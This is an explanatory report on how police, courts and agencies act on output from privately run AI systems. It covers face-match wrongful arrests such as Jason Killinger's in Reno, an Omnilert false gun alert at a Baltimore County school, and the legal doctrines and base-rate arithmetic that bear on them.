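# When the State Acts on Private AI: Police, Courts and Benefits

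## How private AI output reaches the state, and the law that applies

Police, courts and benefit agencies in the United States act on the output of AI systems that private companies build or run. In September 2023 a police officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger, a truck driver, after a casino's facial recognition software returned what its guards called a 100 percent match with a man the casino had barred, according to Keyser-Cooper's *Complaint* (2025), the lawsuit that Killinger's lawyer filed. In 2017 a jury in Rochester, New York, convicted Silvon Simmons of a gun offence after prosecutors relied on audio that the gunshot-detection company ShotSpotter had analysed, but the judge later threw out the verdict. Around the New Year of 2021, California's unemployment agency suspended about 1.1 million claims that fraud-detection software from Thomson Reuters had flagged, and more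 than half turned out to be legitimate.

The handoff is the moment when the output of a privately run AI system reaches an official who can act on it. A mistake usually does its victim little harm until then, but after the handoff it can lead to a night in jail, a conviction or the loss of a month's rent. The company or other non-state body that runs the system is the private deployer, and its relationship with the state takes one of three forms.

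Sometimes a company runs AI for its own purposes, and an employee contacts the police when the system flags something. A casino might scan faces to keep out barred gamblers, for example, or a chatbot company might scan conversations for threats. The police did not choose the system, have no contract with its owner and may first learn of it when the employee calls. The company also decided what would trigger an alert based on how errors would affect its own business. A false alert that would only require the casino to apologize to a customer could lead to the customer being detained if a police officer relies on it.

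In other cases a vendor runs AI for an agency under contract. For example, a city pays for microphones that detect gunfire, a court system licenses a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and a benefits agency buys fraud screening. The agency has bargaining power that a police officer on the telephone lacks. Before it signs, it can ask for error rates, insist on a test with its own data and reserve the right to inspect the software.

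An official may also consult a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that nobody built or tested for a particular official use. A detective might ask it to draft a report, or a judge's clerk might ask it for precedents. The company that provides the model may not know that the state is relying on it. The official writes the question, decides what background to include, and is often the only person to see the answer before it enters the file. These arrangements can overlap, since a police department may buy a report-writing tool that its vendor built on a general-purpose model.

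### Testing the system and checking the result

An official who receives AI output by any route can ask how often the system is right and whether it is right this time. Validation is testing, by or for a public body, that shows how often a system is right in the state's own use. The testing has to reflect that use because a vendor's test on sharp, well-lit portraits gives a police force little idea of how the software will perform on a frame from a shop's security camera.

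Corroboration is independent evidence that supports a particular output, such as an alibi check or a document. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a pending lawsuit against the city of Jacksonville Beach, Florida, and several officials, Robert Dillon alleges that police relied on a face match instead of investigating. The software had flagged him as the man who tried to lure a child at a local McDonald's. Dillon lives in Fort Myers, on the other side of the state, so an obvious way to corroborate the match would have been to look for evidence that he had been in Jacksonville Beach.

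Evidence is independent if it comes from something other than the likeness the software found, as a bank record or a fingerprint does. An officer who looks at the two photographs and finds the faces alike adds very little, because the software picked out that face for its likeness. A witness who picks the suspect from a set of photographs is open to the same objection if the software put the suspect in the set.

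Some arithmetic shows why an official needs both. Take a venue with 10,000 visitors a day, one of them banned. Its face recognition system always spots the banned visitor, and it wrongly flags one innocent visitor in 10,000. On an average day it gives one correct alarm. It also gives 9,999 × 1/10,000 false ones, which is to say almost exactly one. Precision, the share of a system's flags that are correct, is therefore

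1 ÷ (1 + 0.9999) ≈ 50 percent.

The vendor could truthfully advertise that the system clears 99.99 percent of innocent visitors, and a match would still be wrong about half the time. A match is useful evidence, since it raises the chance that the visitor is the banned one from one in 10,000 to one in two, but it is much weaker evidence than one might expect from the error rate. Even a similarity score of 100 percent would not prove that the visitor is the banned one, because the score measures how alike two images look to the software, and two people can look very alike.

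Precision also depends on how often banned people turn up. If one comes only every tenth day, the same software gives about ten false alarms for each correct one, and precision drops to roughly 9 percent. A laboratory test of the software therefore cannot show how precise it will be at a particular site.

Suppose a guard asks the flagged visitor for a driving licence. In this invented example, 95 percent of innocent visitors can produce a valid one in a name other than the banned person's, but only 5 percent of banned visitors can. If the match had a 50 percent chance of being right, a valid licence in another name cuts that chance to 5 percent. This simple check does more than a large improvement in the software would. But the calculation depends on the initial 50 percent, which only validation can supply. Without validation, an official cannot tell whether a match is a strong lead that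 needs one confirming fact or a weak one that needs several.

Outputs need checking even when a system tests well, because a system that is right 99 times in 100 doesn't show which output is wrong. Some outputs can barely be corroborated. No document can confirm that a particular defendant will commit a crime two years from now, so a risk score's reliability must be judged almost entirely through validation.

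The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Florida v. Harris* (2013, reproduced by FindLaw), which concerned Aldo, a German shepherd trained to smell drugs. Aldo alerted at the door handle of Clayton Harris's truck, and Officer William Wheetley searched it. He found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he did find 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills and other ingredients for methamphetamine. At a later stop Aldo alerted to the truck again, and Wheetley found nothing of interest. Florida's highest court held that the police could not rely on such an alert without records of how often the dog had been wrong in the field. Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests.

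The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that field records mislead in both directions. If a dog fails to alert to a car containing drugs, nobody searches the car or learns of the miss. If it alerts to a car where no drugs are found, it may have correctly smelled drugs that were there earlier. Controlled tests are a better measure because their designers know where the drugs are. A certificate from a genuine testing body, or recent success in a training programme, can therefore be enough to justify trusting an alert if the defence does not contest it. The defence must have the chance to argue that the tests were too lax or that something was wrong with the particular alert, for instance that the handler unintentionally cued the dog.

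Kagan's reasoning is persuasive on error rates but weaker on precision, the share of alerts that are correct. In training, Wheetley hid drugs in some vehicles and left others blank. The share of cars with drugs in them could be far lower on the road, and a dog that did very well in training would then be wrong more often when it alerted. Only field records, despite their faults, bear on this. Kagan also assumed that police forces want accurate dogs, because false alerts waste officers' time. That incentive is weaker for a private deployer, which does not pay for the officers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, urged in its brief to the Court that background research and national standards establish the reliability of future investigative techniques.

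### The legal terms

The central issue in *Harris* was "probable cause", one of six legal ideas that recur in disputes over private AI output. Most come from two amendments to the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, including arrests, and the Fourteenth requires states to follow fair procedures. Section 1983, a statute from 1871, lets people sue those who violate their federal rights while using state authority.

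Probable cause is the level of reasonable belief that US law requires before an arrest or a warrant. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). Police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, had an anonymous letter claiming that a married couple sold drugs, and that the wife would drive to Florida and the husband would fly down and drive the car back loaded with drugs. Before seeking a warrant, officers confirmed the flight, a night in a motel room registered in the wife's name and the start of the drive north. The Court abandoned an older test that required police to show separately that an informant was honest and how the informant knew. A judge instead weighs all the circumstances and asks whether there is a "fair probability" of finding evidence, so strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. The Court put no number on this standard, but said it requires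 less proof than a civil or criminal trial. It also gave significant weight to independent police work that confirms the details of a tip.

The Constitution mostly limits governments. It applies to a private company only if the company is a state actor, meaning that the law treats its conduct as the government's own. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a private nonprofit chosen by New York City to run public-access television channels suspended two producers, who sued. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. A government licence, contract or monopoly does not make a private body a state actor, and neither does heavy regulation. A private body becomes a state actor when it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, when the government compels its conduct, or when the two act jointly. According to Midpage's summary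 of the case, a private contractor may also be a state actor when it carries out a constitutional obligation that the state has delegated, as in *West v. Atkins* (1988), which involved a doctor who treated prisoners under contract.

The Fourth Amendment does not bind private people, so it does not limit searches they make on their own initiative. Under the private search doctrine, police may then repeat such a search without a warrant if they go no further. The doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder inside a tube, called the Drug Enforcement Administration and put the bags back before an agent arrived. The agent took the bags out again and tested a trace of the powder, which was cocaine. Reopening the parcel was not a new search, because the agent learned nothing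 from it that the employees had not already learned. The chemical test did go further, but the Court allowed it because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine. *The Private Search Doctrine After Jones*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online pages, calls it a "curious aspect" of Fourth Amendment law that a private search, even an unauthorised one, destroys the owner's reasonable expectation of privacy.

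*Walter v. United States* (1980), an earlier case that the justices drew on, shows the doctrine's limit most clearly. A private party had opened a misdirected carton of films and handed it to the FBI without watching them. Agents then watched the films on a projector, and a majority found a violation of the Fourth Amendment. The doctrine also does not apply if the private searcher was acting as the government's agent.

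Someone who shows that an official violated the Constitution may still recover no damages, because qualified immunity protects officials unless they violated clearly established law. Under the modern test, which the Supreme Court set in *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), immunity depends on what a reasonable official would have known, not on what the defendant intended. In practice, a plaintiff usually needs an earlier decision on closely similar facts. If there is none, a court may dismiss the claim without deciding whether the conduct was lawful.

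Municipal liability is another route to damages. A US city is liable for a rights violation caused by its own policy, custom or failure to train. The U.S. Supreme Court established municipal liability in *Monell v. Department of Social Services of the City of New York* (1978), a suit by women employed by the city over an official policy that forced pregnant staff onto unpaid leave before there was any medical reason for it. The Court overruled its earlier view that local governments were wholly immune from such suits. But it held that a city is not liable for an employee's wrong merely because it is the employer, so the plaintiff must trace the harm to something the city itself decided or tolerated. In *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), the Court added failure to train as a basis for liability, provided the city showed deliberate indifference to people's rights. Cities cannot claim qualified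 immunity, so this route is useful when the individual officer can claim it.

The Fourteenth Amendment says that no state shall "deprive any person of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". For someone who depends on public benefits, this mainly means notice and a hearing. The agency must say what it proposes to do and why, and give the person a real chance to answer. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before their payments stop, with an opportunity to question adverse witnesses. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court held that the amount of process required depends on what the person stands to lose, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Applying this test, the Court allowed the government to stop George Eldridge's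 disability benefits before holding a full hearing.

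## Face matches from a casino, a shop and a bank

Jason Killinger's arrest in Reno is unusually easy to reconstruct because the officer's body camera recorded the handoff from casino security. Killinger, a UPS driver since about 2006, arrived at the Peppermill casino at about 11:30 p.m. on 16 September 2023. He estimates that he had gambled there hundreds of times. He gave the craps dealer a loyalty card in his own name, and at about 3 a.m. he cashed in his chips. According to Keyser-Cooper, a guard then greeted him as "Mike", asked for identification, read his Nevada driving licence and apologised for bothering him. Moments later, other guards surrounded him, handcuffed him and took him to the security office.

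The Peppermill casino's facial recognition software had matched Killinger to a man whom the complaint calls M.E. The casino had barred M.E. months earlier for sleeping on the premises, so M.E. would be trespassing if he came back. Nobody accused Killinger of cheating, stealing or making a scene, so whether he had broken the law depended on whether he was M.E. The guards had seen him in the casino, and they offered the match and M.E.'s photograph as evidence of who he was.

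### What the officer did with the match

Officer Richard Jager of the Reno police, who had no training in facial recognition, compared Killinger's licence with the casino's copy of M.E.'s. The faces were alike, but much else differed. Killinger held a Class A commercial licence with endorsements for tankers, school buses and double or triple trailers, while M.E. held a Class C licence with no endorsements. Killinger had blue eyes and M.E. had hazel ones. M.E. weighed 50 pounds less, and the licences also showed different heights, birth dates, addresses and signatures. According to the original complaint, M.E. is five years older than Killinger, though the amended complaint of April 2026 gives a different gap.

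Some of these differences prove little. A man inventing a second identity would naturally give it a different birth date and address, and people gain weight. Differences in eye colour and height are harder to explain, and so is a commercial licence, because its holder has to pass extra tests. Killinger's licence was also a "Real ID", which Nevada issues only to people who bring documents such as a birth certificate or passport, a Social Security card and two proofs of residence.

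Jager did make one very useful check when he went outside and asked the police department to look up both licences. Both were valid, and neither man had ever been arrested. The result favoured Killinger, and it was real corroboration because it came from a state database and did not depend on the likeness. In the previous section's invented example, a valid licence in another name cut the chance of a correct match from 50 percent to 5 percent.

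Jager drew the opposite conclusion. He told his supervisor by telephone that he had a feeling the man had a "hookup" at the Department of Motor Vehicles who had registered him under two names. He said he doubted the simpler explanation because the man was acting suspiciously and because "their software is pretty cool". His theory required a corrupt official and a second set of identity papers to help somebody avoid a trespassing ticket. This is a clear example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

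The recording also shows Jager suggesting the correct explanation, that Killinger might have a doppelgänger, as Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* recounts. But he then said that a "reasonable and prudent person" would conclude from the software, the pictures and the driving licence photograph that one man was using two names. He seems to have counted these as three pieces of evidence, when all of them rested on the same facial resemblance.

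Better evidence of Killinger's identity was close by. He had a debit card and the player's card in his pocket. His car, in the casino's parking lot, held a UPS pay stub, a union card, a medical card for drivers, and his vehicle registration and insurance. The casino's gaming office could have looked up how often he played and under what name. Keyser-Cooper alleges that Jager never asked what other identification Killinger had and refused to look at it.

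Jager's supervisor suggested arresting Killinger and checking his fingerprints. This would establish who he was, and Jager had some reason to want certainty, since two valid licences appeared to show the same man. But the suspected offence was minor and both licences carried an address, so the police could have released Killinger and sent a citation later if the match held up. According to the complaint, Jager said he would have issued a citation on the spot if Killinger had admitted to being M.E. Because Killinger told the truth, he was jailed as "John Doe", and his fingerprints then confirmed his name.

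Accounts differ on how long Killinger was in custody. Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism, gives 12 hours, and Our Town Reno reports half a day. *AI facial-recognition lawsuit*, an episode of Conrad and Hackbarth's local news podcast, puts it at about four hours. The gap may depend partly on when each count begins. The guards handcuffed him some time after 3 a.m., and by the camera's clock Jager was still discussing the arrest with his supervisor at 6:12. The original complaint puts Jager's arrival between 4:00 and 4:30, although the camera times it quotes start at about 5:48, and the amended complaint gives a different time.

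### How the match survived the fingerprints

Nobody named Killinger had ever been barred from the Peppermill, so the fingerprint result should have ended the matter. Instead, the name on the arrest papers changed from John Doe to Jason Killinger, and the trespassing charge continued. The amended complaint describes how the match was used after that.

Jager had asked the casino to include the match in its statement, so the file at least showed that software had been used. The defendants in the bank case described below had less evidence of this kind. But the statement also turned a software output into a business's signed account of a crime, which prosecutors are used to trusting. Keyser-Cooper alleges that Jager wrote in his own papers that Killinger had produced "conflicting" identification and had "no documentation" for his claim to be Killinger. If the allegation is right, anyone who relied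 on the file would have thought Killinger was using more than one identity, although all his documents bore the same name.

A magistrate then found probable cause. US magistrates usually decide this on the officer's sworn account, without hearing from the person arrested, so the finding gave the match a judge's authority but no new evidence. A prosecutor later referred the case for investigation as identity theft, a more serious offence than the one the casino had reported. The mistaken match led to this suspicion because anyone who assumed the software was right would see Killinger's genuine licence as part of a fraud.

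A detective eventually found that the casino was wrong. The casino admitted its mistake and settled with Killinger for an undisclosed sum, and the court dismissed the charge. By then, guards, a patrol officer, a supervisor, a magistrate and a prosecutor had all had a chance to stop the case, but each could assume that someone earlier had established who the man was.

### Who can be sued for it

Killinger sued Jager in July 2025. At a deposition in early 2026, Jager testified that the Reno police department's custom and policy was to accept face matches from reputable businesses as a means of identification, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The department had no written policy on facial recognition. By then Jager had attended a training session, and he said he would not make the same decision again. Conrad and Hackbarth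 report that he apologised.

This testimony helps Jager and hurts the city that employs him, because if he followed an established practice, the error looks less like his own and more like the city's. In late March 2026, Judge Miranda Du split the case in roughly this way, holding that Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest itself and allowing Killinger to add the city as a defendant. Claims against Jager for excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabrication of evidence continue.

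The division makes some sense. Few courts had considered an arrest on a casino's face match by September 2023, so the law on it was hardly settled. But an officer needs no ruling about facial recognition to know that he must not write false statements in an arrest report, so the software's novelty does not help Jager on the fabrication claim. The city has no immunity, but Killinger still has to prove that its custom or training caused the arrest, which the permission to add a defendant does not decide.

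The city had access to a model policy from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal agency that supports local police. The policy treats search results as advisory, so a match is not a positive identification and does not establish probable cause without further investigation, according to Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight*. If Reno's officers were regularly acting on searches by casinos, it would be a weak defense for the city to say that the policy concerns searches by public agencies and that its officers ran none.

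How regularly this happened is now in dispute. In August, Conneller (2026) reported in *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others* that Killinger had asked the court for the identities of 168 people whom Reno police cited or transported after the Peppermill's software identified them. The city objects on privacy grounds and adds that only 16 of the incidents took place before Killinger's arrest. It has a point about the date, because the other 152 cannot show what the city knew in September 2023, though they could show whether it changed anything afterwards.

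With the names, Killinger's lawyers could also do something close to the validation that Reno never did. If they can reach the people named, they can count how many matches were wrong. They can't get that number from the redacted reports, because an officer who trusts a match will record it as correct, as Jager did. Even a full count would leave out the alerts that guards dismissed before calling the police.

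The amended complaint alleges thousands of unlawful arrests, far more than the 168 incidents, even counting the correct matches. Killinger would need evidence from many other businesses, or from other police uses of facial recognition. He might also argue that an arrest based on a match alone is unlawful even when the match is correct. That argument is sound if a match alone doesn't establish probable cause, because an arrest must be justified by what the officer knew at the time. But it makes the allegation less alarming than it sounds, since the thousands could then include people who were correctly identified.

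By September, the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, were supporting Killinger, according to *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* (Burt, 2026). The latest report, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026), dated 14 October, describes the case as ongoing, with the city's liability depending on how it trained its officers.

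### A retailer names a robber

In Reno the officer knew that a casino had used software and was able to question the guards who had relied on it. In Harvey Murphy's case, more parties stood between the software and the police. In January 2022 armed robbers took cash and goods from a Sunglass Hut in Houston, Texas. Two years later Murphy sued the department store chain Macy's and EssilorLuxottica, which owns Sunglass Hut. His lawsuit alleges that an EssilorLuxottica loss-prevention employee worked with Macy's to identify a robber. The employee told the Houston police that facial recognition had picked out Murphy.

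Murphy says he was in California at the time. Police arrested him after he returned to Texas and went to renew his driving licence. Prosecutors later concluded that he was not the robber. He alleges that three men beat and raped him in jail shortly before his release. These remain one side's allegations in a civil suit. The alleged assault is the most serious harm that anyone in this section attributes to a private face match.

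The police had a second piece of evidence, since a Sunglass Hut worker picked Murphy's picture from a set of photographs. But he was in the set because of the face match, so the worker's choice was not independent of the software. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, the ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler count at least seven people whom police wrongly arrested after photo line-ups of this kind. Murphy's line-up was weaker still, because the investigator who named him and the witness who chose his picture worked for the same corporate group.

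When a police report includes a retailer's identification, the defence lawyer may see only a name and an eyewitness. The report need not include which company's software ran the search, how good the camera footage was, whose photo collection contained the defendant's face or who the other candidates were. If the software returned ten faces and an employee chose one, the real robber might be among the other nine.

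### A bank asks a mailing list

Kimberlee Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone posing as account holders withdrew thousands of dollars from SunTrust and Truist bank branches in three Maryland counties. A financial crimes investigator at the bank's headquarters sent an image of the suspect from security footage to Crimedex, a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the image through facial recognition software and replied with Williams's name and photograph, as Yu and Wessler recount.

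Nobody has publicly identified the person who ran the search. The bank investigator told police in Montgomery County that Williams had been identified "using facial recognition software", but did not say who had run the search or how. The detectives there knew that software was involved, so they could have asked. The investigator told police in the other two counties less, writing that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case.

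The second message implied that somebody had recognised a face they had seen before, but no such person existed. The mention of another county's investigation also made the identification look stronger, although that investigation rested on the same search result. One error can spread between police forces in this way without anybody lying. Three forces could each point to suspicion elsewhere, when the only evidence was a face returned by an unknown stranger's software.

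The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked similar. They did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, though she had posted on social media from Oklahoma during the relevant weeks with her location attached. One of the frauds involved a cheque made out to a name unconnected with the accounts, and they did not pursue that name either. According to Yu and Wessler, who wrote when the ACLU sent letters to the three police forces on Williams's behalf, the detectives did not tell the court about the face search when they applied for arrest warrants. This is her advocates' account, and no court has ruled on it.

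On 23 June 2021 Williams went with a daughter on a food delivery to a military base in Oklahoma. Guards at the gate ran a routine identity check and found the Maryland warrants. She spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma awaiting transfer and then in two Maryland counties. Prosecutors dropped the last charges in December. By the time the jail released her, without a phone or money and halfway across the country from home, she had lost her job.

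### What the defence can ask for

The harder a face match is to trace, the less able the defence is to contest the identification. In Reno, the match appeared in the casino's statement, so Killinger could ask the Peppermill for its settings and error records. In Houston, a company had supplied the name, and Murphy would first have to work out which company held them. In Maryland, two of the three police forces had no indication that software had been used, and Williams could not have known that there was anything to ask for.

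The usual US remedy, disclosure by the prosecution, does little here. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and later cases extended the duty to evidence held by the police. The duty usually does not cover a private company's records. If the bank never told the detectives which database produced Williams's photograph, the prosecution had nothing to disclose on that point. The defence can seek a subpoena, but it has to know whom to name, and a software vendor may object that its methods are trade secrets.

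Defendants can get a lot of useful information about a face search when police ran it. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New York detectives had searched for a robbery suspect on behalf of a New Jersey force. A New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the software, its error rates and how the search had produced the defendant's picture. The defence can use those facts to show a jury that other people were plausible suspects. Prosecutors could obtain them because a cooperating police force had run the search. If the match had come from an anonymous reply to an email list, they would have had very little to hand over.

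In November 2026, the federal court for the Eastern District of Kentucky decided *Osorio v. Kilmer* (No. 2:26-cv-00004), which concerned AI conclusions that police had not corroborated and the qualified immunity of officers who relied on them. Police ran the search themselves in that case, as they did in the cases of Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps. A sheriff's office employee ran the search in Dillon's case, according to ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*. Marshals arrested Lipps in Tennessee on a North Dakota warrant. An agency that runs its own searches chose the software, can train its staff and can keep a record of each search.

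The ruling therefore applies to private matches only by analogy, and lawyers can argue the analogy both ways. If the fault is a failure to corroborate, it shouldn't matter who owned the software, and an officer who knows nothing about a casino's system has even more reason to look for other evidence. The officer could reply that a named employee of an established business had reported a crime, and that courts usually treat identified citizens as more reliable than anonymous informants. But trusting identified citizens makes most sense when they report what they saw. A guard who reports a match is passing on the output of software whose accuracy he probably can't assess.

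The decision also does little to clearly establish the law for officers elsewhere, because a federal trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same district. A 2026 decision also could not have warned Jager in 2023. Killinger's claim against the city remains the more promising way to test whether police may treat a private match as an identification.

### What shops' own systems get wrong

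These arrests became public because somebody sued or found a lawyer. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is a rare record of a private system's ordinary errors, including many that never reached the police. The Commission alleged that Rite Aid ran facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 and built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people, often from poor-quality images. When the software returned a match, it alerted staff, who might follow the customer, search them, order them to leave or call the police.

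The Commission alleged thousands of false matches. In one five-day period the system issued more than 900 alerts for a single person on the watchlist, in over 130 stores from coast to coast. Nobody could have visited them all in that time, so some of the alerts had to be wrong, and a simple check for impossible travel would have caught the problem. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another incident employees called the police about a Black customer, although the watchlist picture showed a white woman with blonde hair.

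According to the Commission, Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, and one vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. False alerts were also more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas. The company disputed the allegations and said the programme was a limited pilot that it had ended years before. But it accepted an order that banned it for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance and required it to delete the images and the algorithms built from them. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the facts. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, while the ban was still in force.

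British retailers can subscribe to Facewatch, a company that runs a shared watchlist. A shop reports a suspected thief, and cameras in other subscribing shops alert staff if that person comes in. Three known mistakes went wrong at different points in this process:

| Customer | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Sara", who has kept her name private, at a Home Bargains shop in Manchester in 2024 | Facewatch identified her as somebody on the watchlist | Facewatch acknowledged the error, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch supported her legal challenge |
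| Danielle Horan, at two Home Bargains shops in the Manchester area in 2025 | The system recognised her, but the shop had wrongly reported her for stealing toilet rolls | A review found that she had paid for them |
| Warren Rajah, at a Sainsbury's in London in 2026 | The alert concerned another customer, and staff approached the wrong man | Sainsbury's apologised and blamed staff rather than the software |

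More accurate software would have helped only Sara. Horan's case is the most troubling for a police officer who receives such an alert, because the face match was correct but the accusation behind it was false, and checking the match would not have revealed that. To corroborate a watchlist alert, an officer would need to ask for evidence of the alleged theft as well as of identity.

Facewatch advertises accuracy of 99.98 percent, which could mean either that two in 10,000 alerts are wrong or that the software wrongly flags two in 10,000 innocent shoppers. In the second case, a chain that scans a million faces a month would get about 200 false alerts. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated the company and concluded in 2023 that it had a legitimate purpose in preventing crime. After Facewatch made changes, the regulator took no further action.

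### The case for using face matches

The British Retail Consortium, a trade body, estimated that retailers suffered more than 20 million thefts in the year to August 2024, at a cost of £2.2 billion. Shop workers face threats and violence from some repeat offenders, and a guard who has never met a violent customer needs help to recognise him. Police in Sparks, the city next to Reno, cite a rise in shoplifting offences of nearly 70 percent in a decade, according to The Nevada Independent's *Sparks is using facial recognition to fight shoplifting*. They plan to compare suspects with the county sheriff's photographs of people already booked into jail, and then carry out a separate analysis. Critics object that the plan gives up a good deal of privacy to solve low-level crimes.

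Few figures exist on crimes solved with private systems, though police have better ones for their own searches. James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, wrote in 2019 that detectives had requested 7,024 face searches in 2018. The searches produced possible matches in 1,851 cases and led to 998 arrests. That is a substantial contribution, and O'Neill stressed that a match was only a lead. But arrests are an imperfect measure of success, because the total does not show how many of the 998 people were guilty or how many cases detectives would have solved anyway. Yu and Wessler note that New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a face search, though he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

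The best evidence from shops comes from New Zealand, where the supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island tried facial recognition in 25 stores in 2024. The system scanned about 226 million faces, counting repeat visits, and produced 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208 as matches. An evaluation estimated that the trial reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16 percent. In 2025 the country's Privacy Commissioner found that the trial complied with privacy law.

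On those numbers, staff confirmed about 69 percent of alerts. Some of the other 31 percent may have been correct, and staff may have confirmed a few wrong ones, since they were judging the same likeness as the software. Even so, the trial suggests that a shop can benefit from a system that is wrong fairly often, provided staff check each alert before acting on it and an error usually causes only an awkward moment. A police officer who treats the same alert as an identification accepts a similar error rate for arrests.

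## Gun alerts from school cameras and street microphones

A supermarket has time to check a doubtful face match before anyone acts on it. A gun alert allows less time, because people could die during a few minutes' delay if the gun is real. But officers who believe it is real will arrive with their weapons drawn. Public bodies buy gun detection under contract, so they can decide in advance who receives an alert and who has to check it. Baltimore County's school district had made those decisions by October 2025, and its staff rejected a false alert within two minutes, but armed police still came.

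### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools bought its gun-detection software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, under a $2.66 million contract that runs until May 2027, according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023). The software searches images from existing security cameras for people and the objects around them. When it finds something that looks like a gun, Omnilert's own reviewers check the image and decide whether to forward it. Trained staff in the district's safety department then either validate the alert and call the police or cancel it. Principals and some police officers also receive the alert. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the copies sent to other school staff as "for awareness purposes".

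On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, sat outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating Doritos. He told Griffin (2025) that he had finished them and put the bag in his pocket a few minutes before the police arrived. The district's timeline begins at 7:04 p.m., when Omnilert issued a gun alert. By 7:06, two of the district's safety officials and a police department liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours were over, so the officer called the local precinct, and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

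According to the district's record, the patrol officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". A dispatcher could have used the same words if a teacher had seen a pistol. The description omitted that the report came from software and that three people had already looked at the image and found no gun. One of the three worked with the police department that was now sending cars. Similarly, in Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator told detectives that somebody had "recognized" her.

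Four students who were there that evening have since sued. Their complaint alleges that at least six police cars arrived, many officers had their guns drawn, and officers ordered the teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. An officer then explained that "it's the Omnilert", according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report of the complaint.

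### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigates complaints about public schools, reported on the incident in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner reports that fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened it as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The investigators concluded that somebody zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the second text, which announced that the alert had been cancelled. The principal reported noticing it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

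The principal's mistake was easy to make because the district sent out the alert before its own staff had checked it. The alert went to fifteen recipients at once, each of whom could call for help. The safety department could cancel it in Omnilert's system but could not make the other fourteen read the cancellation. Early alerts are useful because a principal near a real gunman would want to lock the doors without waiting two minutes for the safety office. A link showing the alert's current status could have kept that benefit while letting the principal see at 7:17 that the alert had been canceled.

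The Inspector General similarly recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and that the district review how many people receive alerts. The Inspector General also called for training twice a year. School officials told the investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but produced no attendance records. The investigators found only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training.

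Staff needed to know how rarely the alerts were serious. The district had received thousands since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent had required a call to the police. The students' complaint treats the rest as false positives, which may slightly overstate the error rate, because the software could correctly spot a gun on a visiting officer's belt without anyone needing to call the police. Even so, a principal who received an alert and knew nothing else about it should have assumed it was probably harmless.

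The alert gave the opposite impression, if the complaint is right that it reported 90 percent confidence. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), a press release from the civil rights group representing the students, calls this a 90 percent probability that a gun was on campus. But a confidence score, like the similarity score of a face match, is not the probability that the alert is correct. The district had the records to calculate a more useful number and put it next to the score, which is the share of its past alerts that had turned out to need the police.

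### Whether the system worked as intended

The Baltimore Banner reported the following week that Omnilert and school officials said the technology had worked as intended. That is defensible for the camera software, because a detector that almost never misses a gun will also flag many harmless objects, and the company expects people to rule those out. An Omnilert spokesperson said the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun, but declined to release the image. Allen, who said police had shown it to him, thought "it looked like a bag of chips".

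The Inspector General instead found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip. Either way, the defence covers only part of what the district bought, because Omnilert also supplied human reviewers and the messages that carried alerts and cancellations. The complaint alleges that those reviewers looked at the image and missed the mistake, though the district's own staff saw it almost at once. If that is true, the company's review did little more than give the impression that someone had already verified the alert.

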